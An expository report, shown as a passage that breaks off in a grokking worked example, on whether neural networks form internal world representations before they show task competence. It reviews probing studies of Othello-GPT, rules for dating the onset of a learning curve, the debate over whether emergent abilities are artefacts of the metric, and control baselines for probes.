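# Whether Internal World Representations Precede Behavioral Competence in Trained Networks

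## World representations, task performance and training checkpoints

A world representation is activity inside a neural network that encodes the state or structure of the environment behind the network's data. For example, a network that reads lists of board-game moves may come to encode where the pieces stand, and one that reads computer code may come to encode a variable's value at a given line. Each of these is a latent state, a fact about the environment that the network never receives directly and would have to work out. Behavioral competence is success at a task, measured from the network's ordinary outputs, for instance by the share of its predicted moves that are legal.

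Many trained networks have both an internal world representation and the ability to do their task, but which appears first, or whether they appear together, is an open question. The question grew out of a dispute over whether networks that predict sequences hold some model of the process behind their data or only a long list of correlations. It also matters in practice because a representation that reliably came first could give warning of an ability that tests do not yet detect.

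*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses "world model" in the sense that matters here, to mean an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the latent state of the process that generates the data. In reinforcement learning, the phrase means a component that explicitly computes what will happen next, which is a stronger requirement.

### Training runs and checkpoints

A neural network uses a fixed recipe to combine an input with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and produce an output. The weights start out random. At each training step, the network makes predictions on some examples, a formula scores how far those predictions are from the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. After many steps, a network that began by guessing may predict almost perfectly, but the training procedure doesn't itself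 record what changed inside the network or when.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network from one moment in training. Researchers can load checkpoints from different steps, such as step 1,000 and step 8,000, and run the same tests on each. One test scores the network's outputs, and another measures its internal activity, which is the numbers each layer passes to the next as the network processes an input. Both scores can then be plotted against the training step on the same graph.

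Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that learned to close nested brackets of twenty kinds. Each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Over the course of training, they plotted the network's accuracy, how well a decoder could recover nesting depth from its internal activity, and how much of its attention went to the correct opening bracket. All three curves had levelled off by step 5,000 of a 500,000-step run. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the structure is recoverable before the task has fully converged, but the curves are so close that the plot shows little more than that all three rose early and at about the same time. Deciding which curve rose first requires a stated rule for when a curve has risen, and the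 next section covers such rules.

### Othello-GPT

The standard example is a network that predicts moves in Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. A square's color therefore depends on the flips since the opening, which a list of moves doesn't record. The board is a well-defined latent state that the network isn't given but a researcher can easily compute.

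Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of Othello moves, with each of the 60 playable squares as one "word". One version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization does not explain the synthetic version's result, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from training every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games.

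How competent a network appears depends on the metric, even in a game as simple as Othello. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves, whereas Li and colleagues had looked only at its top choice. That probability rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. A network can therefore look flawless on one metric and merely good on another, which would change the point in training at which it counts as competent.

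To find out whether the network encodes the board, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. The researchers freeze the network, run games through it, record the activity at one layer after each move, and train the probe to label every square as empty, black or white. They then score it on activity that it did not see in training. With a probe that has one hidden layer of its own, reading from the seventh of the eight layers, their results line up with the legality scores:

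| Network | Illegal top predictions | Squares the probe mislabels |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.2% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 11.4% |
| Synthetic games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

In the untrained row, the probe labels about three quarters of the board correctly even though the network has no learned representation, because random weights still pass along traces of which squares appear in the move list. Probe scores can therefore be interpreted only by comparison with a control baseline of this kind, as the next section explains.

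A simpler probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, did poorly at first, with more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network, which predicts moves for black and white in turn, encodes each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. When they trained the same kind of probe to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", its accuracy reached 99.6%. A probe can therefore fail even when the network represents the information, if it does so in a different format from the one the probe was trained to detect.

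A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. Researchers can test this with a causal intervention, editing the internal activity and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Li and colleagues adjusted the activity until the probe's output was a board with one disc's color changed, then ran the remaining layers with repeated edits. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missed legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they scored the unedited predictions on the altered board. On boards that no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This result is more telling because those positions cannot have appeared in training. Nanda and colleagues got an equally clear effect by adding a single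 vector, the "mine" or "yours" direction from their probe, at each layer (0.10 errors, compared with 2.72).

Other groups have since repeated the finding. Chawla and colleagues, for example, trained networks on Othello variants with altered rules and could again read and edit the networks' internal representation of the board.

These results come from finished networks, so they do not settle the order of learning. The table above compares an untrained network with two trained ones and includes no checkpoints from partway through training. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, recorded how often their Othello networks played legally as training went on, but they fitted their probes only after freezing the finished weights. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, trained a network on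 real games and tested it on random legal ones. Where it played illegal moves, its attention also failed to capture a causal structure among the moves. This links inner structure to competence across inputs in one finished network, but it does not show which developed first.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onward, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This is the order of computation within a single prediction, so it doesn't show which ability the network learned first.

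### Decoding, steering and ordinary behavior

A fact is decodable once a probe can recover it from the network's activity. It can drive behavior once an edit to that activity changes the output accordingly. It affects ordinary behavior once the unedited network's answers depend on it. These three conditions need not be met at the same checkpoint, and some may never be met.

The smallest network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, with one layer and one attention head, plays legal moves about 95% of the time, and a probe can read the board from its activity. When they edited the board representation in one-layer networks, the moves did not change to match, but in a four-layer network they did. Sharma and colleagues found something similar in the bracket network. They could decode nesting depth, but deleting the decoded directions did not reduce accuracy on their harder tasks. Blocking the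 network's attention to the one correct opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link. From a further experiment, they conclude that the depth signal probably helps steer that attention. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result in an ordinary language model, OLMo-2-1B. A probe recovered with high accuracy what the model should infer about the hidden state of a random process, but replacing the activity wholesale did not change the model's predictions.

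Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked all three quantities across the public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. Each trial lists six pairs of names and tasks, adds some distracting text, and asks for the task that belongs to one name, so chance accuracy is 0.167. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 at the first checkpoint to 0.972 at the last, while the model's accuracy reached only 0.610. In separate trials, they pushed the model's internal activity toward the answer the probe had read, which corrected 1.9% of the model's mistakes early in training and 66.8% late in training.

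The data do not show that the representation came first. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the two accuracy curves began to rise at different times and detected no difference. The probe was also already above chance at the first checkpoint, so its accuracy began to rise before the record starts. The curves do differ in how steeply they rise and where they end.

In their steering experiments, the model answered about a quarter of the trials correctly at step 8,000. Steering toward the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 mistakes, while steering toward the probe's reading fixed 56. The later layers therefore responded to the right signal long before the model produced it unaided. Because the experimenters had to supply the correct answer, this is evidence that the later layers could use the signal, not that the model already knew the answer.

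A gap between probe and output can also arise with no information lost inside the network at all. Write $R$ for the final internal state, $S$ for the scores the network computes from it for each candidate answer, $\hat{Z}$ for the top-scoring candidate and $Z$ for the correct one. Each stage depends only on the one before, so uncertainty about the correct answer can never shrink along the way:

$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$$

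A probe may beat a network's output only because it uses information in the output scores that doesn't affect which candidate the network picks. Suppose the first of two candidates always scores 0, while the second scores −1 when it is correct and −2 when it is not. The network always picks the first, even though the second score shows which candidate is correct. On the final model's errors, Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a decoder of the internal state with a decoder of the scores and detected no advantage for the internal state.

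### The possible orders

Two curves, one for the world representation and one for competence, allow four outcomes.

- Representation first: the layers that build the encoding improve before the readout, the last step that turns internal activity into an output, learns to draw on it.
- Together: the output depends on the encoding directly, so the same corrections that sharpen the internal map improve the predictions.
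- Competence first: a collection of narrow rules handles most cases, and an accurate map forms only later, as training works on the errors that remain.
- Competence without the representation: surface regularities or a simple lookup suffice for the task, and training never rewards the network for tracking the latent state.

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) gives a small, carefully qualified example of representation preceding performance. At a checkpoint where the network solved only 2.5% of new two-step problems, an internal signal sensitive to their content measured 93.25, compared with 88.5 for a control. This was less than four points above the limit of 89.5 that the researchers had set in advance, and the result comes from a single checkpoint.

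*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) provides some evidence that an Othello network's board representation and its move prediction depend on each other. The paper trains a "myopic" network, in which the computation at each position is optimized only for predicting the next move, not later ones. This network encoded the board much more weakly than an ordinary one, trained less stably and never performed as well. These results are consistent with representation and performance improving together during training, but they don't demonstrate it.

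*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) locates individual neurons that behave like the narrow rules in the competence-first account. A later section covers how much of the network's play they explain.

Competence without the representation is the hardest outcome to establish. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a network trained on championship games. When two openings lead to the same board, the network may accept a next move after one and reject it after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. This behavior is good evidence that the network lacks a sound representation of the board. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a language model that could choose competently between two actions while a probe for an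 intermediate target scored 0.020, well below the 0.195 of a baseline that used only surface features of the text and the model's own choice. A follow-up showed that the setup had made the probe insensitive to the labels it was meant to distinguish, so its failure could not prove that the model lacked the representation.

### Why the order matters for early detection

Developers usually learn that a network has an ability by testing its outputs, but the ability may be partly in place before it shows up there. If the internal representation forms before competence, probing successive checkpoints gives developers lead time, the amount of training between the onset of the representation and the onset of competence. If the two emerge together, a probe adds little to a good behavioral test. If competence comes first, the probe detects the ability late, and developers who take a negative result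 as reassurance are worse off than they would be without a probe. If a network becomes competent without ever forming the representation, the probe will not detect the ability at all.

A monitor that reacted to decodability alone could also raise false alarms. It would flag the one-layer Othello network and the bracket network, even though editing or deleting the decodable facts in them has little effect on their output. Adding an intervention takes more effort but helps, because it tests whether the rest of the network responds to the encoded fact.

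A probe can also go out of date as a network trains. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted one to a language model before further training on coding tasks and applied it unchanged to later checkpoints, where its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When they refitted the probe at every checkpoint, its accuracy fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from not updating the probe as the network changed.

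## How the order of two learning curves is measured

To measure a lead time, researchers must first decide which checkpoint marks the onset of each curve. Published studies use different rules for this, and two reasonable rules can put the same pair of curves in opposite orders.

### Onset rules

The most sensitive rule dates a curve's first improvement to the checkpoint where it is 5% above its baseline value. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used this rule in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of AlphaZero on the board game Hex. AlphaZero learns board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In Hex, each player tries to build an unbroken chain of pieces across the board.

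Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, set a higher bar. Billa trained transformers with between 405,000 and 151 million weights on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. A task counted as acquired at the first checkpoint where accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. In an appendix, Billa also tried a rule scaled to the final checkpoint. Under this rule, a curve has risen once it covers a chosen fraction $f$ of the distance from its first value $s_0$ to its last value $s_T$:

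$$\frac{s_t - s_0}{s_T - s_0} \ge f$$

Suppose a run has eight checkpoints with the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Task accuracy | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If onset is defined as a rise of five percentage points, the task curve's onset is at step 1,000 and the probe curve's is at step 3,000, so competence comes first. If onset is defined as reaching 50% and holding it for three checkpoints, the probe curve's onset is at step 0 and the task curve's is at step 4,000, so the representation comes first. If onset is defined as covering half the distance to the curve's own final value, both onsets are at step 4,000.

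Lucky guesses can trigger a rule that dates onset from a small rise in accuracy, especially when the test is short. Simon Lam-Muir, in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, followed a network's accuracy on 40 difficult questions over 1,643 frames of training. The network scored zero in 71.3% of the frames, never got more than three questions right, and ended at zero. A rule that required a rise of five percentage points would still have recorded an onset the first time the network got two right. Lam-Muir's preregistered classifier similarly mislabelled the curve as a gradual climb, because it relied on the curve's maximum. Requiring the rise to last for several checkpoints prevents most of these false onsets.

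A fixed accuracy threshold can be close to the score a network would get by guessing. In Billa's parity task, the network must determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, so always giving the same answer scores about 50%. In the two-digit comparison task, the answer is "less", "equal" or "greater". If both numbers are drawn evenly from 10 to 99, they are equal only once in 90 times, so always answering "less" scores about 49%. Billa reports the same accuracy for the three smallest networks at the last checkpoint before they count as having acquired the task. So on both tasks, crossing 50% may mean only that a network has started to beat a constant answer.

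Billa checked thresholds from 30% to 70% and windows of three, five and ten checkpoints. On the hard tasks (addition, multiplication and remainders after division), the internal measure changed before the task was acquired at every setting. On the easy tasks, the order depended on the threshold. A very high threshold can also exclude a stage that was mostly learned. Lam-Muir required more than 95% accuracy, so one stage of training that reached 91.3% never counted as complete.

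The scaled rule depends on the final score, so researchers can apply it only after training and can't use it as an early warning. The onset may also move if the run continues for longer. The measured order can also depend on the fraction chosen. Billa compared the timing of an internal measure, which a later section covers, with the rise in the log probability the network gave to the correct answer. In the 85-million-weight network, the internal change came before the halfway point of that rise in 22% of hard-task cases and before the 90% point in 100% of them.

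### The gap between checkpoints

No onset rule can detect a lead shorter than the gap between checkpoints. A curve that is below the threshold at step 1,000 and above it at step 1,500 crossed somewhere in between. If the probe first passes at checkpoint $t_i$ and the task first passes at checkpoint $t_j$, the true lead lies between two limits:

$$t_{j-1} - t_i \;<\; \text{lead} \;<\; t_j - t_{i-1}$$

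When both curves pass at the same checkpoint, either could have come first, by up to one checkpoint interval. When the task passes one checkpoint after the probe, the probe came first, by up to two intervals. These limits assume the scores have no noise.

Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 steps up to step 50,000, and every 2,000 steps after that. The checkpoints are close together when most tasks are learned. But two of the networks learned to multiply two-digit numbers only at steps 54,000 and 56,000, when a lead of 1,500 steps could go unnoticed.

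Checkpoint spacing is a bigger problem in language models, which learn a lot early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) dated the onset of 35 word categories in Pythia-160M. It defined onset as an accuracy of at least 0.55, or 0.05 above the starting accuracy if that was higher, held for three checkpoints. The onsets fell between steps 128 and 1,000, a range with only four checkpoints, and 19 of the 35 fell on step 256, so the order of those 19 cannot be determined.

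Sometimes probe accuracy has finished rising by the first trained checkpoint. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained probes to separate pairs of contrasting cases for 164 constructs. The median accuracy was 0.653 on the untrained network and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, and it stayed there. Such a curve shows that the information became readable early, but not at which training step, so there is no date to compare with a behavioral curve.

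Results still vary between runs when checkpoints are denser. Billa repeated the training with three random seeds, which set the starting weights, and the step at which a hard task was acquired typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps. The safest method is therefore to compare a probe curve and a task curve from the same run, then check whether their order holds in other runs.

### How the metric can create a sudden rise

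The onset of competence also depends on how the test awards credit. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps in ability come from the metric. Both papers compare models of different sizes, but the same reasoning applies to one model at successive checkpoints.

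Their argument starts from a smooth improvement. Suppose that a model's average error on each token (the unit of text it predicts, such as a word or a digit) falls steadily as its number of weights $N$ grows, following $L(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. The probability of getting a token right is then $p = e^{-L(N)}$, which rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that an answer has $k$ tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. If the tokens are independent, the accuracy is

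$$\text{exact-match accuracy} \approx p^{k} = e^{-k(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

As per-token accuracy $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, exact-match accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens, $k(1-p)$, falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The exact-match curve therefore stays low and then rises sharply even though the model improves at a constant rate.

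Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family of language models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced exact-match accuracy with a count of token errors, the sharp rises became gradual, even though the models' outputs were the same. They also generated more test questions and found that every model in the family scored above chance. A model with an accuracy of 0.2% will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, either exact match or a metric that gives full credit if the model's top choice is the correct option and none otherwise. In a footnote, Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false, but they argue that the approximation still reproduces the shape of the published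 curves.

The argument shows that a metric can create a jump, but it doesn't follow that every jump arises this way. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey they have since revised, collect several replies:

- Counting wrong tokens is a questionable measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9,724 and a model answers 2,724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.
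- Du and colleagues trained three language models and still found jumps on two knowledge tests when they used continuous metrics.
- Gu and colleagues found sharp transitions in validation loss, which is also continuous, when they mixed a small, fact-rich dataset into web text.
- Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks per size and found that, near the transition, runs split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. The chance of success rises smoothly with size, even though any single run may appear to jump.

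The survey reports that Sun and Wang examined thousands of public models on twelve tests and found no sharp transitions in any of them. The replies by Du, Gu and Zhao make it hard to attribute every jump to the metric. The study by Zhao and colleagues gives another reason to repeat a run before trusting the order of two curves.

When one curve counts tokens and the other counts whole answers, the difference in metrics alone can make one appear to lead. Suppose that a probe and a network's output have the same per-token accuracy $p$ at every checkpoint, and that the threshold is 50%. The probe passes when $p$ reaches 0.5. The network passes on a five-token answer only when $p$ reaches 0.87, because $0.87^5$ is about 0.5. For an eight-token answer, $p$ must reach 0.92. The probe would appear to lead by however long training takes to raise $p$ from 0.5 to the level the network needs.

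### Testing a published gap

For each task at medium difficulty, Billa's study reports two scores from the last checkpoint before the network acquired the task. One is the network's exact-match accuracy, and the other is the per-token accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the correct next token from the network's final layer. The probe scored higher on every task. Billa concludes that the internal activity contains task-relevant information before the network can use it, and notes that the two scores measure different things.

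The formula from Schaeffer and colleagues can show how much of the gap comes from the different units. In the table below, the probe and network scores come from Billa's study, and the other figures were added for this report.

| Task | Weights in network | Probe, per token ($p$) | Tokens ($k$) | $p^k$ | Lowest possible share of answers with no probe error | Network, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
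| Add two-digit numbers | 405,000 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Add two-digit numbers | 7.4 million | 0.80 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Multiply one digit by two digits | 405,000 | 0.76 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Copy five digits | 25.2 million | 0.95 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Sort five digits | 405,000 | 0.98 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

For addition in the smallest network, the probe's whole lead could come from scoring the probe on single digits and the network on complete answers. A probe that gets each digit right 75% of the time would get about 42% of three-digit answers completely right, and the network got 43%. The probe's lead on multiplication in the same network could be explained the same way. For sorting, a probe that gets each of five positions right 98% of the time would get about 90% of lists completely right, but the network sorted only 34% correctly, so a large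 gap remains.

The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent and equally difficult, and that every answer has the stated length. The last assumption is only approximately true for addition. If the numbers are drawn evenly from 10 to 99, about 40% of the sums have two digits, which raises the expected figure from 0.42 to 0.48, still close to the network's 0.43.

The independence assumption matters less for sorting, because a simple bound holds without it. If the probe gets 2% of tokens wrong and each answer has five tokens, at most 10% of answers can contain an error. The probe must then get at least 90% of the lists completely right, compared with the network's 34%. If the answers also contained spaces between the digits, there would be nine tokens and the bound would be 82%, still far above the network's accuracy. The same bound shows a gap for addition in the 7.4-million-weight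 network, where the probe must get at least 40% of answers right and the network got 29%.

On remainders after division, the smallest network got 46% of answers right and the probe scored 79%. Answer length can barely affect this gap, because nearly all of the answers at this difficulty have a single digit. The scoring unit therefore accounts for the gap on some tasks and not on others. Researchers could avoid the problem by scoring both the network and the probe on whole answers, or both on individual tokens.

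A gap between the probe's score and task accuracy at one checkpoint, even if real, does not show how much earlier the probe's curve rose. Billa chose each checkpoint because the network was about to pass 50% task accuracy, so low task accuracy was guaranteed. Measuring the lead would require finding the step at which the probe's curve rose, using the same rule and unit as for the task curve. It would also require knowing how much of the probe's 0.98 on sorting comes from the network rather than the probe.

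### Control baselines

Because a probe is trained, it can learn part of the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They also created a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, which it kept in every sentence. Grammar couldn't help with these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity.

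A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech, but it could have reached almost the same accuracy by memorizing words. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on parts of speech.

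Controls can also reverse an ordering. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 and 31.4 points). They suggest that the first layer makes it easier for the probe to identify individual words. Checkpoints could differ in the same way. If early training makes inputs easier to tell apart, raw probe accuracy would rise even if the network had learned nothing about the latent state.

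Researchers disagree about how to build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in a control task a word such as "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, although it can be either in real text. The task therefore reduces to memorization and barely resembles language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the network's activity. This measure reflects both the effort of learning the probe and its final accuracy, and it does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

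A control has to block the shortcut that the probe might use. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues moved every cell of the board to a random new position, using the same rearrangement for all boards. The shuffled boards contained the same information but no longer showed the patterns that matter in Hex. They then subtracted the score of a probe trained on the shuffled boards from the original probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two controls. Its probes predicted whether patching in a particular internal state would recover the correct answer. States from earlier in a chain of reasoning did so more often, so one control tested whether the probe was only detecting a state's position in the chain. The other shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it.

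An untrained network, the control used with Othello-GPT, shows how accurate probes are before training, which shuffled labels cannot show. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, which is chance, while probes on the untrained network scored a median of 0.653 or 0.802, depending on which part of the network they read. Researchers who used only shuffled labels would attribute this initial accuracy to training. With an absolute threshold of 0.70, the onset for the typical 0.802 probe would be step 0.

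Number comparison in Billa's study is an extreme example. The 25.2-million-weight network learned the two-digit version by step 100, the first checkpoint after training began. Before training, the network got none of the answers right, but the probe already scored 0.97 per token. Billa attributes high scores like this to the probe, which can learn to match structured inputs to a small number of outputs even when the network's weights are random. The answer format probably also raises the score, because the network spells out "LESS", "EQUAL" or "GREATER" one letter at a time, and the first letter determines the rest.

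Even a real rise above the baseline may reflect something simpler than the representation being studied. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probed a language model for moral content and defined the onset as the first checkpoint where average accuracy across 16 layers reached 0.70. The standard probe reached that threshold at step 1,000. But the paper concludes that this step marks when moral vocabulary became separable, not when the model began to encode how words combine into a moral judgment. To test for the combined meaning, the researchers trained a probe on three types of sentence construction and tested it on a fourth. On the finished model, this probe scored 0.848, while a classifier based only on which words were present scored 0.598.

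These studies suggest running the control at every checkpoint and applying the onset rule to the difference between probe and control accuracy. A control run only on the final network cannot show whether an early rise came from the network or the probe. *Learning to Read Out* found that probe accuracy in Pythia-160M started close to the level of two controls and then rose above them. The paper repeated the timing analysis on the larger Pythia-1B without those controls, so the evidence from the larger model is weaker.

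### When the test items change during training

Lam-Muir's study used strong controls but could not produce a learning curve for the representation. Lam-Muir trained two networks, each with 30 million weights, to answer questions about an invented world by following a chain of relations from one entity to another. One network was trained on questions written in English-like sentences and the other on the same questions written in bare symbols, with 40 possible answers. Lam-Muir fitted probes to predict the answers to questions that the network had not yet answered correctly.

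On the English-like version, the probe found the right answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for both chance and a probe on an untrained network. A baseline that used only how common each answer was scored 4.8%, less than one percentage point below the probe. About 1% of 1,000 tests with shuffled labels did at least as well as the real probe, and only 16 of the 40 answers contributed any correct predictions. With symbols, the probe scored 10.2%, compared with 4.6% for both the untrained network and the frequency baseline, and none of the 1,000 shuffled tests matched it. Information about the answer was therefore present before the network could give it, but in the English-like version there was very little of it.

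The next step was to fit the same probe at successive checkpoints to see when the trace first appeared. This failed because the study probed only questions the network was still getting wrong. Each question left the set when the network learned it, so the remaining questions were the hardest for the network.

Suppose a probe is tested only on questions the network has not yet learned, and it can read the answers to 20 of the 100 that remain. If the network then learns those 20 and nothing else changes, the probe's accuracy falls from 20% to zero, because every question it could read has left the set. On a graph, the representation would seem to disappear just when it became useful. If the network instead learned questions the probe could not read, the probe's accuracy would rise even though no representation had improved.

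Lam-Muir looked for a fixed group of questions that stayed eligible over a range of checkpoints and included at least two questions for each of the 40 answers. No such group existed, even across two neighboring checkpoints. Only 54.6% of eligible questions stayed eligible from one checkpoint to the next, and 8.9% became ineligible because the network had started to answer them correctly. Lam-Muir chose not to smooth the curve or relax the requirements, and concluded that the question could not be answered with this design, so the failure is not evidence that the trace never grew.

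Billa avoided this problem by probing the same 200 examples for each task at every checkpoint. But a fixed set mixes questions the network has learned with questions it hasn't, so a rising probe score may come mainly from questions the network already answers correctly. A researcher could save the predictions for each question and compare when the probe first got it right with when the network did. Fixed questions and repeated controls would make that comparison meaningful.

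### Information that a network contains but does not use

Even a well-measured probe onset marks only when information becomes decodable. The one-layer Othello network and the bracket network showed that decodable information may have little effect on output. Lam-Muir cites work by Ravichander and colleagues showing that probes can recover properties a network does not need for its task, including synthetic noise.

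Lovering and colleagues paired their probes with behavioral tests for the same concepts. One concept is the bridge, in which two pieces share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. The researchers built boards where the system had to respond this way or lose, so passing showed that it could use the bridge in play. They did not run a causal intervention, and they note that their results don't establish that failing to recognize a concept causes a failure to use it.

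The choice of behavioral test can also change the order. On these concept tests, the system began to improve before probe accuracy did. But when Lovering and colleagues measured play by Elo, a rating of overall strength, play and probe accuracy improved at the same time.

Causal interventions on the encoded fact at each checkpoint, like Ravulapalli and Chadha's steering experiments, would add a third curve. This curve needs the same safeguards as the other two, including a control edit, because a large enough change to a network's activity can alter its output even if the edited direction doesn't carry the fact. In a separate test covered in a later section, Jin and Rinard change the meaning of the symbols the probe has to interpret, to check whether the probe itself is computing the fact instead of reading it from the network.

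## Grokking and parity as cases of progress before test accuracy rises

A network can reach perfect accuracy on its training examples, keep failing on new ones for thousands of steps, and then start getting nearly all of them right within a short stretch of training. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 for small transformers trained on arithmetic-like tasks, and named it grokking. Grokking is the best-understood case of a representation forming before competence, because researchers have worked out what one grokked network computes and can look for that computation at earlier checkpoints.

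### Modular addition in a small transformer

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 5 follows 4 or that 0 follows 112. It has to learn this circular order, the structure behind the data, from examples.

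The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. Each training step used the whole training set, so a step is the same as an epoch (one pass through the training data). Training also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that a weight stays large only if it keeps improving the predictions. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about step 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

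The scoring method cannot explain this jump. Each answer is a single token, so there are no partly correct answers to mark as wrong. The test loss also falls abruptly, though it varies continuously with the probability the network gives to the right answer.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by adding angles. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$, called the frequency, is how many times the 113 numbers wind around the circle. Adding 113 makes $k$ full turns, so a sum of 113 or more lands on the same point as its remainder after division by 113.

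The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle. Its embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies these values for $a$ and $b$. Write $A$ and $B$ for the angles of the two numbers, so that $A+B$ is the angle of their sum. The attention layer and the neurons after it then combine the values using the standard identities

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

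$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

Finally, the output layer computes the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for each candidate answer $c$ as a weighted sum of the two quantities above. The cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only when $c$ is the correct remainder.

For example, 5 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 7. At frequency 1, neighboring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The first row below gives the scores for the seven candidate answers. The second row repeats the calculation at frequency 2, where neighboring numbers are 102.9° apart.

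| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
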